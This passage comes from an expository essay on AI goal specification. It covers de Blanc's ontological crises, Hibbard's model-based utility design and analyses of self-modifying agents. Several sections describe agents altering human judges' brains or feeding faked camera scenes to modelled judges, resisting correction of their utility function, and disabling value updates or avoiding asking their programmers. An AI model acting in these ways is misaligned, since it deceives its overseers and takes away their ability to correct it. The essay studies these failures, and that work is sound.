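where the sums run over all actions x. The first two terms test how well the old model imitates the new one, and the last two test the reverse. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which makes the sizes of the tables incompatible. This version follows his description in words.)

### A corridor with an extra square

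De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

His program started from random maps and made small improvements until it could find no more. It found several different local optima. The best of ten runs gave this translation:

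| Square in the five-square model | Matching square in the four-square model | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, which agrees with most people's intuition.

No match can be perfect, because the old model has four squares and the new one has five. Suppose the agent is on square 3 of the long corridor and moves right, which takes it to square 4. To predict this through the old model, φ first places the agent on old square 2, with probability 0.503, or on old square 3. Moving right takes it to old square 3 or 4. The map ψ then takes old square 3 to new square 4 with probability 0.715, and old square 4 to new square 5. The correct answer therefore gets a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715, or 0.36, and this case adds about 1.5 bits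 to the total divergence.

De Blanc observed that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the two ends and roughly true of the old model's inner squares, which return to themselves about 85 per cent of the time. But the middle square of the long corridor does so only 28 per cent of the time, and is more likely to come back as square 2 or square 4. A goal about the middle square would lose much of its precision if the agent had to translate it into the shorter model.

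### What the method can't settle

De Blanc called his method ad hoc and hoped others would find better ones. It applies only to finite models with the same sensors, actions and time steps, and it isn't practical for large models. The corridor example needs two maps of 20 numbers each, but if each model described the world with 20 yes-or-no facts, each map would need about a trillion numbers.

He also suggested that the agent might not need two models. Its designers could write a single model, assign utilities to only some of its states, and have the agent generalise to the rest. That would still leave the question of how it should generalise.

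The requirement that labels be irrelevant causes another problem. Suppose an agent's model contains two rooms that look the same, its only action moves it to the other room, and its goal is to be in the first room. Even if the new model is an exact copy of the old one, two translations have zero divergence. One matches each room to itself, and the other swaps them, which reverses the goal. The agent could break the tie by checking which room each model places it in after the same history, but de Blanc's quantity doesn't include the history.

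### Applying the procedure again

Hibbard, whose book does not cite de Blanc, has his agent apply the designer's procedure to each new model as if it were the first, rather than translate the old utility function. In his 2012 paper, he accepts that the binding may change as the agent learns.

He considers these updates necessary, because a utility function based on an approximate model is approximate too, and the agent can make it more accurate as its history and computing power grow. The updates would also continue indefinitely. Hibbard calculates that the universe has far more possible states than a trillion years has of the shortest meaningful intervals of time, so he regards any convergence on the true model as purely theoretical. (An agent might have a motive to stop the updates, which is a separate problem.)

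The two methods can lead to opposite results in Hibbard's first toy world. The designer uses "the unobserved variable" to mean r, but in one accurate model the phrase matches w, which is true when exactly one of r and v is true. An agent with limited computing power might first find the longer model, which uses w, and later the shorter one, which uses r. Changing the language in which the agent writes its models could cause the opposite switch.

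| Change of model | Goal if the agent applies the description again | Goal if the agent translates its old goal |
|---|---|---|
| From the model with w to the model with r | r, as the designer wanted | w |
| From the model with r to the model with w | w | r, as the designer wanted |

The two models have the same structure, so de Blanc's method can translate exactly between them, preserving the agent's existing goal and any mistake in it. Hibbard's method can correct a mistake, but it can also introduce one because the agent never compares the new binding with the old.

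Hibbard's procedure must pick out the same thing in every model the agent might learn, including models that no person has seen. Designers who start with a model they understand, as in de Blanc's approach, avoid this difficulty at first, but they still depend on translating the goal when the model changes.

Another of Hibbard's proposals might help. He suggests adding built-in functions for known physical, biological and social processes to the modelling language to speed up the search for models. A program's length would include its calls to these functions but not their definitions, so the agent would tend to choose models that used them. Successive models might then share some recognisable parts. But the same bias could keep the agent from adopting a better theory that didn't use these functions.

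His method of questioning modelled people about their values also reduces the problem, because the agent asks its questions through its ordinary actions and observations, which stay the same when the model changes. A switch from solid objects to particles would not break the method if the new model still accurately predicted people's answers.

### Is there a right answer?

Even the corridor example has more than one defensible answer. De Blanc remarks that, "stretching plausibility a bit", the agent might stand one step short of the right end, because the corridor turned out to be longer than it expected. "The right end" and "three steps from the left end" described the same square in the old model but describe different squares in the new one, and the old goal doesn't determine which one the designer meant.

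De Blanc's method chooses the right end because of the sensors. If it matched new square 4 to old square 4, the old model would predict a reading of "right end" on a square where the agent sees neither end, and the divergence would be infinite. But if the designer had wanted the agent to stand under a lamp three steps from the left end, the method would send it to the wrong square.

One commenter on Wei Dai's post called the general problem "severely underdetermined". We can require the coin-collecting robot to keep collecting coins in familiar surroundings, but many utility functions over particles would meet that requirement and differ elsewhere. Wei Dai worried instead that no translation would be acceptable. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so they would want a principled scheme, but evolution may have put our models of the world together too haphazardly for one to exist. For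 this reason, he thought people should take nihilism more seriously.

Another commenter replied that our values already apply to the real world. One process turns the world into a person's mental model, and a second turns that model into a judgement. Together they assign a value to any state of the world, whatever it is made of. So a translation exists, but it isn't obviously the one people want. If a hologram of a diamond fools someone, the combined process values it as highly as a diamond. To exclude such cases, we would have to make further choices about what counts as deception.

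Wei Dai thinks people face such a crisis too. Our everyday models treat the self, other people and inanimate matter as basic. In these models, pain works like a tag attached to a person, but physics contains no such tag. He suggests that people have coped by keeping their old model and values and using the formulas of modern physics only to improve certain predictions, so they don't have to decide which patterns of particles constitute pain.

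Some readers saw no crisis. One had no trouble eating apples after learning that they are made of atoms. Another asked for a concrete moral problem, and someone offered the question of when a fetus or an animal can feel pain. Wei Dai expected the human approach to fail in a future with many copies of one person, or with merged minds that had no clear boundaries.

He also rejected the usual example of a successful human transition, a believer's loss of faith in God. He argued that removing gods from a model of gods, people and matter is a small change compared with moving to a model made of particles. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) similarly criticizes the AI literature for using examples that usually have a fairly obvious resolution.

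An artificial agent could copy the human approach by predicting with its new model and evaluating with its old one. But to score a predicted arrangement of particles, it would first have to translate the particles into coins and furniture, and that translation is the map de Blanc was looking for. The choice of map matters only in situations where the candidate maps disagree, but we can't learn what the designer would have wanted in those situations by comparing the two models.

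### Concepts that survive a change of theory

Two papers from 2025 address when a translation is possible. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), each model represents an event as a list of numbers, one per feature. A "linear ontology translation" is a fixed table of weights that converts one model's list into the other's for every event. If such a translation exists and the old utility function was a weighted sum of the old features, the agent can compute the same utility as a weighted sum of the new ones.

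This condition is stricter than having the same information. If the toy world has one yes-or-no feature for each of its eight states, r is the sum of the four features for the states in which r is true, so a linear translation exists. In the model with s, v and w, r equals v + w − 2vw. Because the last term is a product, no fixed weights on s, v and w can produce r, even though the agent can calculate it easily.

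*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which a concept from an old theory is certain to have a counterpart in a new one. A latent variable is "natural" with respect to two parts of the world if it accounts for the connection between them and either part alone determines it. Temperature in a sealed container of gas is a good candidate. A thermometer in the left half gives the same reading as one in the right half, and once we know the temperature, learning the details of one half barely helps us predict the other.

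Suppose a new theory also explains everything that connects the two halves, using its own hidden variables. Given those variables, the halves are independent, yet the same temperature can still be read from either one. Independent quantities can agree every time only if the value is already fixed, so the new variables, whatever they are, must determine the temperature. By this argument, the goal of de Blanc's temperature-controlling agent would still be well defined after the switch to quantum physics.

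The guarantee holds only if the old theory predicted both parts correctly, and it shows only that a counterpart exists. The agents still have to work out which words refer to which variables over which parts of the world. The guarantee also doesn't cover something that leaves evidence in only one place. If the only sign of a person's pain were in their own brain, for example, no second source would determine it, and a new theory of the brain might have no variable or combination of variables that matched the old idea of pain.

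## How does Hibbard's book turn human values into a utility function?

A goal about one pump or one man's health leaves out nearly everything else people care about, and an agent pursuing it could do great damage to the rest. Hibbard wanted a goal that covered human values as a whole. He first tried to describe one in 2001, in prose.

In his column of that year, Hibbard argued that laws could not control a super-intelligent machine, because it would search them for loopholes like a lawyer. He wanted designers to give it emotions instead, above all "unconditional love for all humans". They would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build the result into a more intelligent machine as its source of reward, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever it had been doing.

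Hibbard already saw a danger in reducing happiness to a single number, since a machine that maximised average happiness might be rewarded for causing the deaths of unhappy people. He suggested a mother's love as a better model, because a mother values each child and puts her energy where it is needed. His book later turned both ideas into equations.

### Smiley faces

Yudkowsky used the 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure in a chapter on AI and global risk, which he circulated in draft in 2006 and published in 2008. He asked whether a recogniser trained on human faces would also count a tiny smiley face as a smile. If it did, a superintelligent machine might cover the galaxy with tiny smiley faces.

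Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about this by email in June 2006. Hibbard (2006) objected that the chapter went straight from his proposal to the US Army's problems with neural networks, although he had never suggested using networks like the Army's. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, replied that other AI researchers had made similar mistakes, and that he had singled out Hibbard because Hibbard had published his.

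In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the argument contradictory because it assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too unintelligent to tell a tiny drawing from a human face. But Hibbard confuses what the machine knows with what it is rewarded for. The tank agent knows that it programmed its own gauge to read "full", and an observation-based goal still gives it the maximum reward. Hibbard's stronger point is that designers can train a recogniser to tell drawings from faces, and that face recognition already worked well on surveillance video.

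Even a perfect recogniser wouldn't have saved the proposal, because the machine could alter people instead of pictures. A correspondent in the same debate suggested that it would find the pleasure centres in people's brains and leave them switched on. Hibbard (2006) answered that there is a form of happiness other than drug-induced ecstasy, and cited psychologists' distinction between hedonic happiness, meaning pleasure, and eudaimonic happiness, meaning a life lived well. The distinction changes what the machine should look for, but a machine able to alter brains could also make them show signs of eudaimonic happiness.

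Six years later Hibbard conceded the point in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), writing that the AI would modify humans so that it could satisfy them more easily. He credited Hutter and Dewey with the general form of the problem and declared the smiley-face argument "moot", which it is in the sense that he had withdrawn the design. But Yudkowsky's objection concerned a recogniser that makes mistakes, and any method that learns a concept from examples still has to answer it, as the inspector's log showed.

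Hibbard's book calls the problem he conceded "corrupting the reward generator", and a model-based utility function doesn't prevent it by itself.

### An agent that only learns

The book's replacement for the 2001 proposal starts from the problem that values are hard to write down. Hibbard describes experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women's faces. The researchers then handed each man the photograph he had chosen, but sometimes secretly switched it for the other, and many of the men explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. He concludes that people can't state their values as rules. Translation software improved when it began learning from large samples of real language instead of relying on linguists' rules, and he hopes machines can learn values the same way.

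Learning human values takes a powerful AI, but a powerful AI is safe only if it already has those values. To address this circularity, Hibbard divides the work between two agents. The first, π_model, learns an environment model and never acts in the world. The second, π_act, acts in the world and takes its utility function from that model.

To learn how people and things respond, the learning agent needs a history that includes actions. A large number of surrogate agents supply those actions. Each surrogate talks with one person and none communicates with another surrogate, so none can build a model of human society. Hibbard wants to avoid a system like that of Omniscience, an imaginary company that supplies everyone with an electronic companion and connects all the companions to one server. The server would contain a model of how every idea spreads and how to influence every person. The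 learning agent observes the surrogates' conversations, along with people's dealings with one another and with physical objects, for a period its designers choose. It then outputs the most probable program.

Hibbard proves that the learning agent "will report the model λ(h_m) to the environment accurately" and do nothing else. This model is the most probable program for h_m, the history the agent has observed. That history is complete before the agent calculates the model, so no report can change it, and the agent gains nothing from a false one. The agent also doesn't predict what people will do with its report.

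The proof is sound, but it covers little. "Accurately" means the agent reports the program its formula selects, and that program may still be wrong about the world. The surrogates only hold conversations, but the acting agent may do things no surrogate ever did, so the model has to predict the effects of those actions without any examples.

It also doesn't cover the surrogates, which act. Hibbard assumed in his 2012 conference paper that they would be safe. Keeping them apart stops them from pooling information, but people talk to each other, so a surrogate's bad advice to one person could still affect many. Once the model exists, its owners also have the detailed picture of society that made Omniscience dangerous.

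### Putting the question to a modelled person

To evaluate a possible future, the acting agent runs the model to the end of that future and asks a modelled person to score their recent experience from 0 to 1. It asks through the same channel the surrogate used to talk to the real person. Parents or guardians answer for young children.

The model is random, so the same person may answer differently on different runs. Hibbard takes an average:

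u_d = Σ P(z″ | z′) × w(z″) / Σ P(z″ | z′)

Here d is the person, z′ is the model's internal history up to the end of the possible future, each z″ is a continuation in which the person answers within a time limit, and w(z″) is the answer. Suppose a modelled woman answers 0.8 with probability 0.5 and 0.6 with probability 0.3, and fails to answer in time with probability 0.2. Her score is (0.4 + 0.18) / 0.8 = 0.725, where the divisor is the probability that she answers in time.

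The agent will score too many futures for real people to consider each one. Hibbard compares the agent's knowledge of people to a long-married couple's ability to finish each other's sentences. He also contrasts his method with an election, in which voters have to predict the results of their choices. The agent makes the predictions instead, and people only have to say how much they like the outcome.

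### Judges who stay in the present

So far, the modelled person judges a future as someone living in it, and the agent can change her before she does. Suppose a resident of the tank agent's town scores a future with running water 0.9 and one with dry taps 0.3. Repairing the pump works with probability 0.8, so its expected score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.78. The agent prefers to leave the pump alone and operate on her brain so that she is delighted with dry taps, because she would then score them 1.

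Hibbard's solution is to have people judge the future as they are now. The utility function, u(h_m, h_x, h′), has three arguments:

- **h_m** is the history from which the agent learned its model.
- **h_x** is the history up to the moment at which the judges live.
- **h′** is the possible future that they judge.

The acting agent sets h_x equal to h_m, so today's people judge the future. To show it to each person, the agent runs two copies of the model, one simulating the world at the end of h′ and the other simulating the person as she is today. It connects the two so that the simulated person can explore a short stretch of the future through pictures and sound, steering her view, before she gives it a score.

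Today's resident sees a future with dry taps and a version of herself that has had brain surgery. If she scores that future at 0.05, the agent repairs the pump instead. Nothing the agent does tomorrow can change what she thinks today, so it no longer benefits from altering her.

This removes the incentive to change the judge, but the judge can still be wrong. The resident looks in only briefly, and if she sees a cheerful woman in a pleasant house, she may never discover the operation. Hibbard concedes that visualising a life is less accurate than living it, but expects that people will collectively give low scores to catastrophes they can see.

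A plan could also influence the modelled judges by filling the future with persuasive messages, and chapter 7 has no safeguard against this. In his chapter on testing, Hibbard has a similar worry that an agent might write a bribe into a simulated world for its human testers to read.

### Adding up the scores

The agent has to combine everyone's scores. Hibbard admits there is no rigorous basis for adding them, because they are subjective. But an agent that couldn't combine them would have to serve one person, who would become a dictator. Hibbard treats the limit of 0 to 1 on each score as a form of "one person, one vote", and expects averaging over many people to smooth out individual inconsistencies.

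The limit caps what each person can contribute, but it doesn't give everyone equal influence. Suppose one person scores future X at 1 and future Y at 0, while three others score X at 0.4 and Y at 0.6. Y would win a vote by three to one, but X has the higher average score, 0.55 to 0.45. Someone with extreme scores has more effect than someone with moderate ones, and Hibbard notes that a person who gives every future the same score has none.

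An average can also favour a future in which some people do badly. The philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that inequalities should benefit the worst-off. Hibbard considers a corresponding rule that ranks futures by the lowest score anyone gives. He rejects it partly because no society helps only its least contented members, and partly because the agent could not raise the lowest score if nothing could satisfy one person.

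He settles on a compromise. Before averaging, the agent passes each score through a function f that always rises but gets flatter as it rises, so that raising a low score counts for more than raising a high one by the same amount. He compares this to progressive taxation. The square root is one such function. (Strictly, his conditions exclude it, because its slope is infinite at 0, but adding a small constant to each score first would fix that.) This table compares the rules for two people and two futures:

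| Rule | Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 | Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 | Preferred future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.55 | 0.50 | The unequal one |
| Lowest score | 0.20 | 0.50 | The equal one |
| Average of square roots | 0.698 | 0.707 | The equal one |

The result depends on how sharply f curves. If f raises each score to a fixed power, the agent prefers the equal future for powers up to about 0.6 and the unequal one for higher powers. Hibbard leaves the choice of f open, although he says the protection of minorities depends on it.

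The function f also makes the agent cautious about risk on a person's behalf, which Hibbard doesn't discuss. The agent applies f to the person's score in each possible outcome before averaging over the outcomes. If a woman has an even chance of a future she scores at 0.9 or one she scores at 0.2, the calculation is the same as for two people with those scores. The agent would rather give her a certain 0.5, even if she would choose the gamble herself.

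### Deaths, births and changing values

In 2001 Hibbard had warned about machines that gain from the deaths of unhappy people. If three people score the present state of affairs at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the average is 0.6. If the agent dropped dead people from its list, the third person's death would raise the average to 0.85. Hibbard therefore keeps dead people on the list with a score of 0, so this death lowers the average to 0.57.

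As Hibbard writes it, though, the rule applies to people who are dead at the moment from which they judge. For the acting agent that moment is the present, when the people it might kill are still alive. The third person's protection therefore depends on the score he gives today to a future in which he has died. Most people would presumably score such a future close to 0, but someone in despair, whom the rule was meant to protect, might not.

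The list contains the people alive at present, so the agent gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please. The list has to grow later, and Hibbard suggests that the people already on it should decide by consensus who else counts as human, including beings created by new means. Until then, unborn people matter to the agent only as far as living people care about them. Hibbard sets the discount factor γ close to 1 so that the agent gives weight to the distant future, but it still judges that future by the values of people alive today.

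Human values will change, so Hibbard has the agent relearn them periodically. He asks whether we would want our world run according to the prejudices of past centuries.

*Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) describes a dilemma. An agent that learns to follow people's changing values has a reason to change those values, while an agent that holds the judges fixed has a reason to stop its own updates. For an agent that learns to predict its own scores, Hibbard proposes letting the values change but giving a score of 0 to any past action that seems to have made people easier to please.

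To test an action, the agent takes the events that followed it and has modelled people score them twice, once as people were just before the action and once as they were n steps later. The difference, δ, is positive if the later people are more generous about the same events. Hibbard offers three possible conditions, and designers would choose one:

- **Condition 1:** δ is never positive.
- **Condition 2:** the average of δ is not positive.
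- **Condition 3:** δ shows no upward trend. In his formula, this means that the sum of each δ multiplied by the number of steps since the action began is not positive.

Three invented cases show how they differ:

| δ over three steps | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, −0.2, 0.05 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| −0.3, 0, 0.2 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| 0.2, 0.1, −0.15 | Fails | Fails | Passes |

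None of the conditions distinguishes corrupting people's values from improving them. For example, teaching people to enjoy music would raise the scores they give to a town with concerts, so the agent would count the lessons as worthless. Yet Hibbard expects an AI with human values to reduce poverty and improve education, and thinks both will change what people value.

The conditions also don't distinguish changes the agent caused from changes it didn't. People may become more generous because of a good harvest or a new fashion, and δ would still penalize the agent's latest action. Under the first condition, a single rise at any later step is enough for an action to fail. If most actions failed for that reason, the agent would learn little about which ones were good. Hibbard doesn't expect a proof that the method will prevent corruption, but hopes to estimate the probability that it will.

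### Does the design rule out human extinction?

Hibbard argued in 2012 that every sane person gives human extinction a score close to the minimum, so the agent's utility function does too, and therefore "no unintended instrumental action will cause human extinction". An instrumental action is one that an agent takes as a means to its goal, such as seizing resources or removing a threat.

Extinction is probably the easiest catastrophe for a judge to recognise, so the first step is plausible. But the conclusion also depends on the agent's predictions being right. An agent that misunderstood some technology could cause an extinction it hadn't foreseen, even if it gave extinction a low value. Hibbard's book explicitly assumes that the agent's predictions and its model of human values will be accurate.

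Even with perfect predictions, a low score for an outcome doesn't stop the agent from risking it. Suppose everyone would always score life at 0.6 if the agent did nothing, and at 0.7 if it carried out a risky plan that succeeded. If the plan fails, everyone dies at once and the score stays at 0. The agent compares 0.6 with 0.7 times the probability of success, so it goes ahead if the risk of extinction is below about 14 per cent, or about 7 per cent if it takes the square roots of the scores first. No one can score extinction below 0, so people who would never accept such a gamble can't express that in their scores. The claim holds only for plans that the agent expects to end in extinction, or to carry a risk of it above these limits.

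### Can the agent avoid looking inside the model?

Hibbard thinks the most important feature of his scoring method is that it doesn't require anyone to understand how the model's internal states produce human behaviour, which he says people don't know how to do.

The method works for reaching the judges because each surrogate has a channel to one person. The acting agent can question a modelled John Smith through his channel, without having to search the model's variables for him.

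It is harder to settle what the judge sees. She can't look at the model's variables, so the agent has to show her the future as pictures and sounds. It produces these through the channels the learning agent used to observe the world, so the judge sees what the sensors would show. If a plan includes replacing the camera feeds with scenes of contented people, the model will predict those scenes and the judge will score them highly. This is the delusion box problem again, except that the person being deceived is a modelled judge. She could approve a video of a diamond that was no longer there, like the people watching the vault in Christiano and colleagues' example.

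Exploring more of the future would help, and so would talking to the people in it, unless the plan had altered them too. To show the person the future as it really is, the agent would have to find the parts of its model that represent people and their surroundings, which is the binding problem again. The rule about deaths also depends on a fact about the model's state that a dead person can't report. Hibbard recognises that another solution would be to extract people's values without this interface, but writes that "we do not know how to do that".

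### Testing and politics

Hibbard lists eight mechanisms in his design and expects a proposal that complex to contain errors. He therefore wants designers to test an agent before releasing it.

The test takes place in a simulation that runs on the learning agent's model. Designers run the proposed agent in it many times, with a goal that concerns only the simulated world. Hibbard argues that such an agent has no motive to behave well just to be let out. Each simulation has to finish before anyone looks at it, so that the agent can't bargain with the testers. The designers then explore the results in a display that combines Google Earth with Vis5D, a program Hibbard helped write for viewing weather simulations. They could also calculate statistics on people's health, wealth and intelligence.

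Testing the agent in a simulation could expose a bad utility function, because the testers would see the kind of world the agent steers towards. It would be much less likely to expose a bad model, since the simulation would share the model's errors. The released agent would also have a different goal from the tested one, because its goal would concern the real world.

Hibbard thinks the greatest risks are political. In the preface he calls his design "collectivist and intrusive" and says it doesn't match his own somewhat libertarian instincts. The agent has to know everyone well enough to predict their opinion of any possible future. He accepts this because the alternative he sees is many competing private AI systems, which could endanger everyone except their owners. He also expects people to accept as much surveillance anyway, in exchange for useful services.

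Hibbard suggests two ways to opt out. Someone could refuse to talk to a surrogate but still let the learning agent observe and model them, so their values would count but might be modelled less accurately. Or they could refuse to be modelled at all, and would then depend on the compassion of people whose values do count.

Hibbard shows that an owner could use the same mathematics to serve a much smaller group, by replacing the equal weights with weights in proportion to shares in a company, or by including only one person. The agent would then look after that person as carefully as it was meant to look after everyone, and would have a reason to keep watching everyone else. Hibbard argues that law and public opinion should treat the people who design and manage advanced AI as representatives of all humanity, and that the public should be able to see what they are doing.

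## Would the agent keep its goal if it could rewrite itself?

Hibbard's design depends on the agent keeping the utility function its designers gave it. An agent that runs on a computer might learn to edit its own program, and it could then replace a demanding goal with one that every outcome satisfies. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that an intelligent agent would not do this, because it is more likely to achieve its present goal if its future self still pursues that goal. Hibbard proved one version of this claim in his 2012 journal paper.

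### The proof

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action from its history. In Hibbard's version, a policy π produces a pair after each history h: an action a′, and the policy π′ that will make the next choice. The tank agent's policy might produce "repair the pump, then keep using this program" or "run the pump, then switch to program 7". Two equations give the value of a policy:

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ × v(π′, ha′), where (a′, π′) is the pair that π produces after h

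v(π, ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) × v(π, hao), summed over all observations o

These equations work like the earlier value equations, except that the agent takes the action π specifies instead of the best action, and then follows whichever policy π specifies.

The agent itself is a policy, π*, that always takes the pair (a, π) with the largest v(π, ha). If several pairs tie and one of them keeps π* in charge, it chooses that one, since Hibbard sees no reason to go to the effort of self-modification for no improvement. He then proves that π* never hands over to another policy:

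1. Suppose that after some history h, the agent takes action a′ and hands over to a different policy, π′. Because of the rule about ties, this must be worth strictly more than taking a′ and keeping π*.
2. Both values are averages over the same observations with the same probabilities. So there must be at least one observation after which π′ is worth more than π*.
3. Call the history at that point h′. The utility of h′ and the discount are the same for both policies, so π′ must go on to pick a better pair than π* does.
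4. But π* picks the best pair available, by definition. This is a contradiction, so the agent never hands over.

The proof does not depend on what u contains, so it applies to any utility function. A reinforcement learner would also keep its goal of receiving a high reward, and it would continue using the delusion box to get it. For a model-based agent, the result rules out only the kind of self-delusion in which the agent first rewrites its goal into one that a delusion would satisfy.

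### What the assumptions do

Hibbard assumes a discount factor that is the same at every step. Without this assumption, an agent could gain by rewriting itself. Suppose the tank agent counts today's utility in full and the next few days' utility at half. A repair tomorrow would lower that day's utility by 0.3 and raise the next day's by 0.4. Today the agent counts both at half, so the repair is worth 0.05. Tomorrow it will count the loss in full and the gain still at half, so the repair will be worth −0.1 and the agent will skip it. Today's agent would therefore gain by installing a program that makes the repair anyway.

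He also assumes that the environment can't read or write the agent's program. Suppose the power company inspects the program and offers cheap electricity only if it includes a rule to stop the pump at peak hours. Installing the rule then changes the probabilities of later observations, so step 2 fails and the agent may do better by changing its program. If the environment can overwrite the program, the agent may not get to decide. Orseau and Ring's 2011 paper on self-modification and mortality addresses this question of access. Their agent evaluates its next program much as Hibbard's does, but they don't specify how it chooses between equally good ones.

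Step 4 needs unlimited computation because it relies on π* finding the best pair every time. A real agent has to approximate, so a replacement that calculates faster or more accurately could be strictly better. Its designers would usually want that change if the goal stayed the same.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that improves itself on limited hardware. Its initial software has one part that deals with the environment and another that searches for proofs. The searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the software itself, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function that can take into account the resources that computing uses. It looks for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it now gives higher utility than continuing unchanged.

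If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching for replacements. A proof that switching is better therefore also shows that switching now is better than waiting for any replacement the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber calls this the Global Optimality Theorem, and it holds if the axioms are consistent. The machine only has to prove which utility is larger, without calculating either. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine will save more time than it takes to install the change.

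The machine would change its goal only if it could prove that the change was useful by its present goal. Hibbard cites this as agreeing with his own result. The machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove, and Schmidhuber notes that for some environments and utility functions it would never prove one. He also describes a relaxed version that switches when it can prove that a change does no harm. Like Hibbard's agent without the rule about ties, that version might rewrite itself for no gain.

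### Which goal judges the rewrite?

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues show that whether an agent would change its goal depends on how it calculates value. Their example is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

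Suppose the tank agent expects an average utility of 0.84 per step if it keeps its goal, for a total of 8.4 when γ is 0.9. If it rewrites its goal to "always 1", it will stop maintaining the pump, and its utility under the original goal will be only 0.2 per step.

| Type of agent | Goal that scores the future | Policy it expects to act | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
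| Hedonistic | The new one | Present or new (the result is the same) | 8.4 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Realistic | The present one | The new one | 8.4 | 2 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal because it judges the rewrite by the new goal, which gives it a perfect score. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might then care only about surviving to enjoy its score. The ignorant agent doesn't account for how a rewrite will change its behaviour, so it is indifferent to rewriting its goal and might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent, the type Hibbard's equations describe, keeps its goal.

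Everitt and colleagues also strengthen Hibbard's result that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, which they point out is true of ignorant agents too. They prove that every optimal realistic policy is safe, however it breaks ties, because any policy it switches to will serve the original goal just as well. They consider this more relevant to safety because designers want to know that nothing can go wrong, not just that a good outcome is possible. They also prove that an optimal policy exists, which Hibbard had assumed.

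Their theorem requires the agent to give every possible observation some probability. Hibbard's agent plans with a single program, which may give zero probability to some observations, such as the random flips in his first toy world. The agent would then rate a replacement policy that behaves terribly only after a flip exactly as highly as the original, so it still needs the rule about ties.

Keeping the original goal is only desirable if it is the right one. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a mistake in its utility function. If it is supposed to learn its values, it will have an incentive to become an agent that doesn't learn. It may also stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers its expected utility.

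### A goal that has to change

Hibbard observed in 2012 that his proposition doesn't stop the agent from improving its predictions, because relearning the model is a fixed part of its program and not a change it chooses by looking ahead. But a model-based utility function has to change each time the agent learns a new model.

Suppose the agent expects its present goal to be worth 0.9 per step, measured by that goal, if it keeps it, and 0.7 per step if it switches to an updated one. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the totals are 9 and 7. The agent judges any change by its present goal, so it would gain by disabling the update, and for the same reason it wouldn't rewrite its goal to "always 1".

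Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, uses the term "motivated value selection" for cases where an agent's current values lead it to manipulate the process that gives it new ones. In his example, taken from an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch, an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that only cakes have value and a 50% chance that only deaths do. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which is right.

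If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3, or 1.5. If it asks, it expects a 50% chance of baking one cake and a 50% chance of causing three deaths. Under its present, undecided values, asking is worth only 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5, or 1, so it doesn't ask.

The agent does better if it scores each outcome with the values it would have by then. This makes asking worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3, or 2. But the agent will still avoid the question if it can predict that the programmers will say "cake", because asking would be worth only 1, while staying undecided would still be worth 1.5.

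Armstrong's remedy is a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to assign to each set of values later must equal the probability it assigns to that set now. An agent that knows the answer will be "cake" must therefore value cake already. The condition has to hold given any fact about the world, because otherwise the agent could still avoid hearing, for instance, that the valuable option is whichever is harder to produce. Armstrong says it isn't clear how to design an agent that satisfies this condition.

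He could, however, describe an agent that is indifferent to having its goal changed. When its goal changes from u to v, it starts to maximise

v − E(v | change) + E(u | no change)

where E stands for the expected value. Suppose it expects 9 from u if nothing changes, and 6 from v if its goal does change. Its new score is v − 6 + 9, which it also expects to be 9, so it gains nothing by blocking the change or bringing it about. (For the last term to have a meaning, there must be a tiny chance that the signal to change fails.)

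An agent that is indifferent to changes in its values would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain under its present goal. It also has no reason to maintain the mechanism that updates its values, and it might build other agents that lack one.

### An agent that learns to predict its own scores

Hibbard proposed having the agent learn the procedure that updates its goal. He also wanted to remove the assumption of unlimited computing power. An agent with limited computing power can't predict what a faster computer would do for it, because it can't do that computer's calculations itself.

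His "self-modeling agent" looks back instead. At time t, it gives each earlier step i a score for how well things have gone since:

ov(i) = [Σ γ^(j−i) × u(h_j), summed from j = i to j = t] / (1 − γ^(t−i+1))

Here h_j is the history up to step j, and ov stands for "observed value". The divisor scales the sum up to what it would be if the agent went on forever in the same way. The agent also rounds each score to one of a finite set of numbers.

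Suppose the tank gauge has read "full", "low" and "full", with utilities of 1, 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9. The score for step 1 is (1 + 0 + 0.81) / 0.271, or about 6.7. The score for step 2 is 0.9 / 0.19, or about 4.7, and the score for step 3 is 1 / 0.1, or 10.

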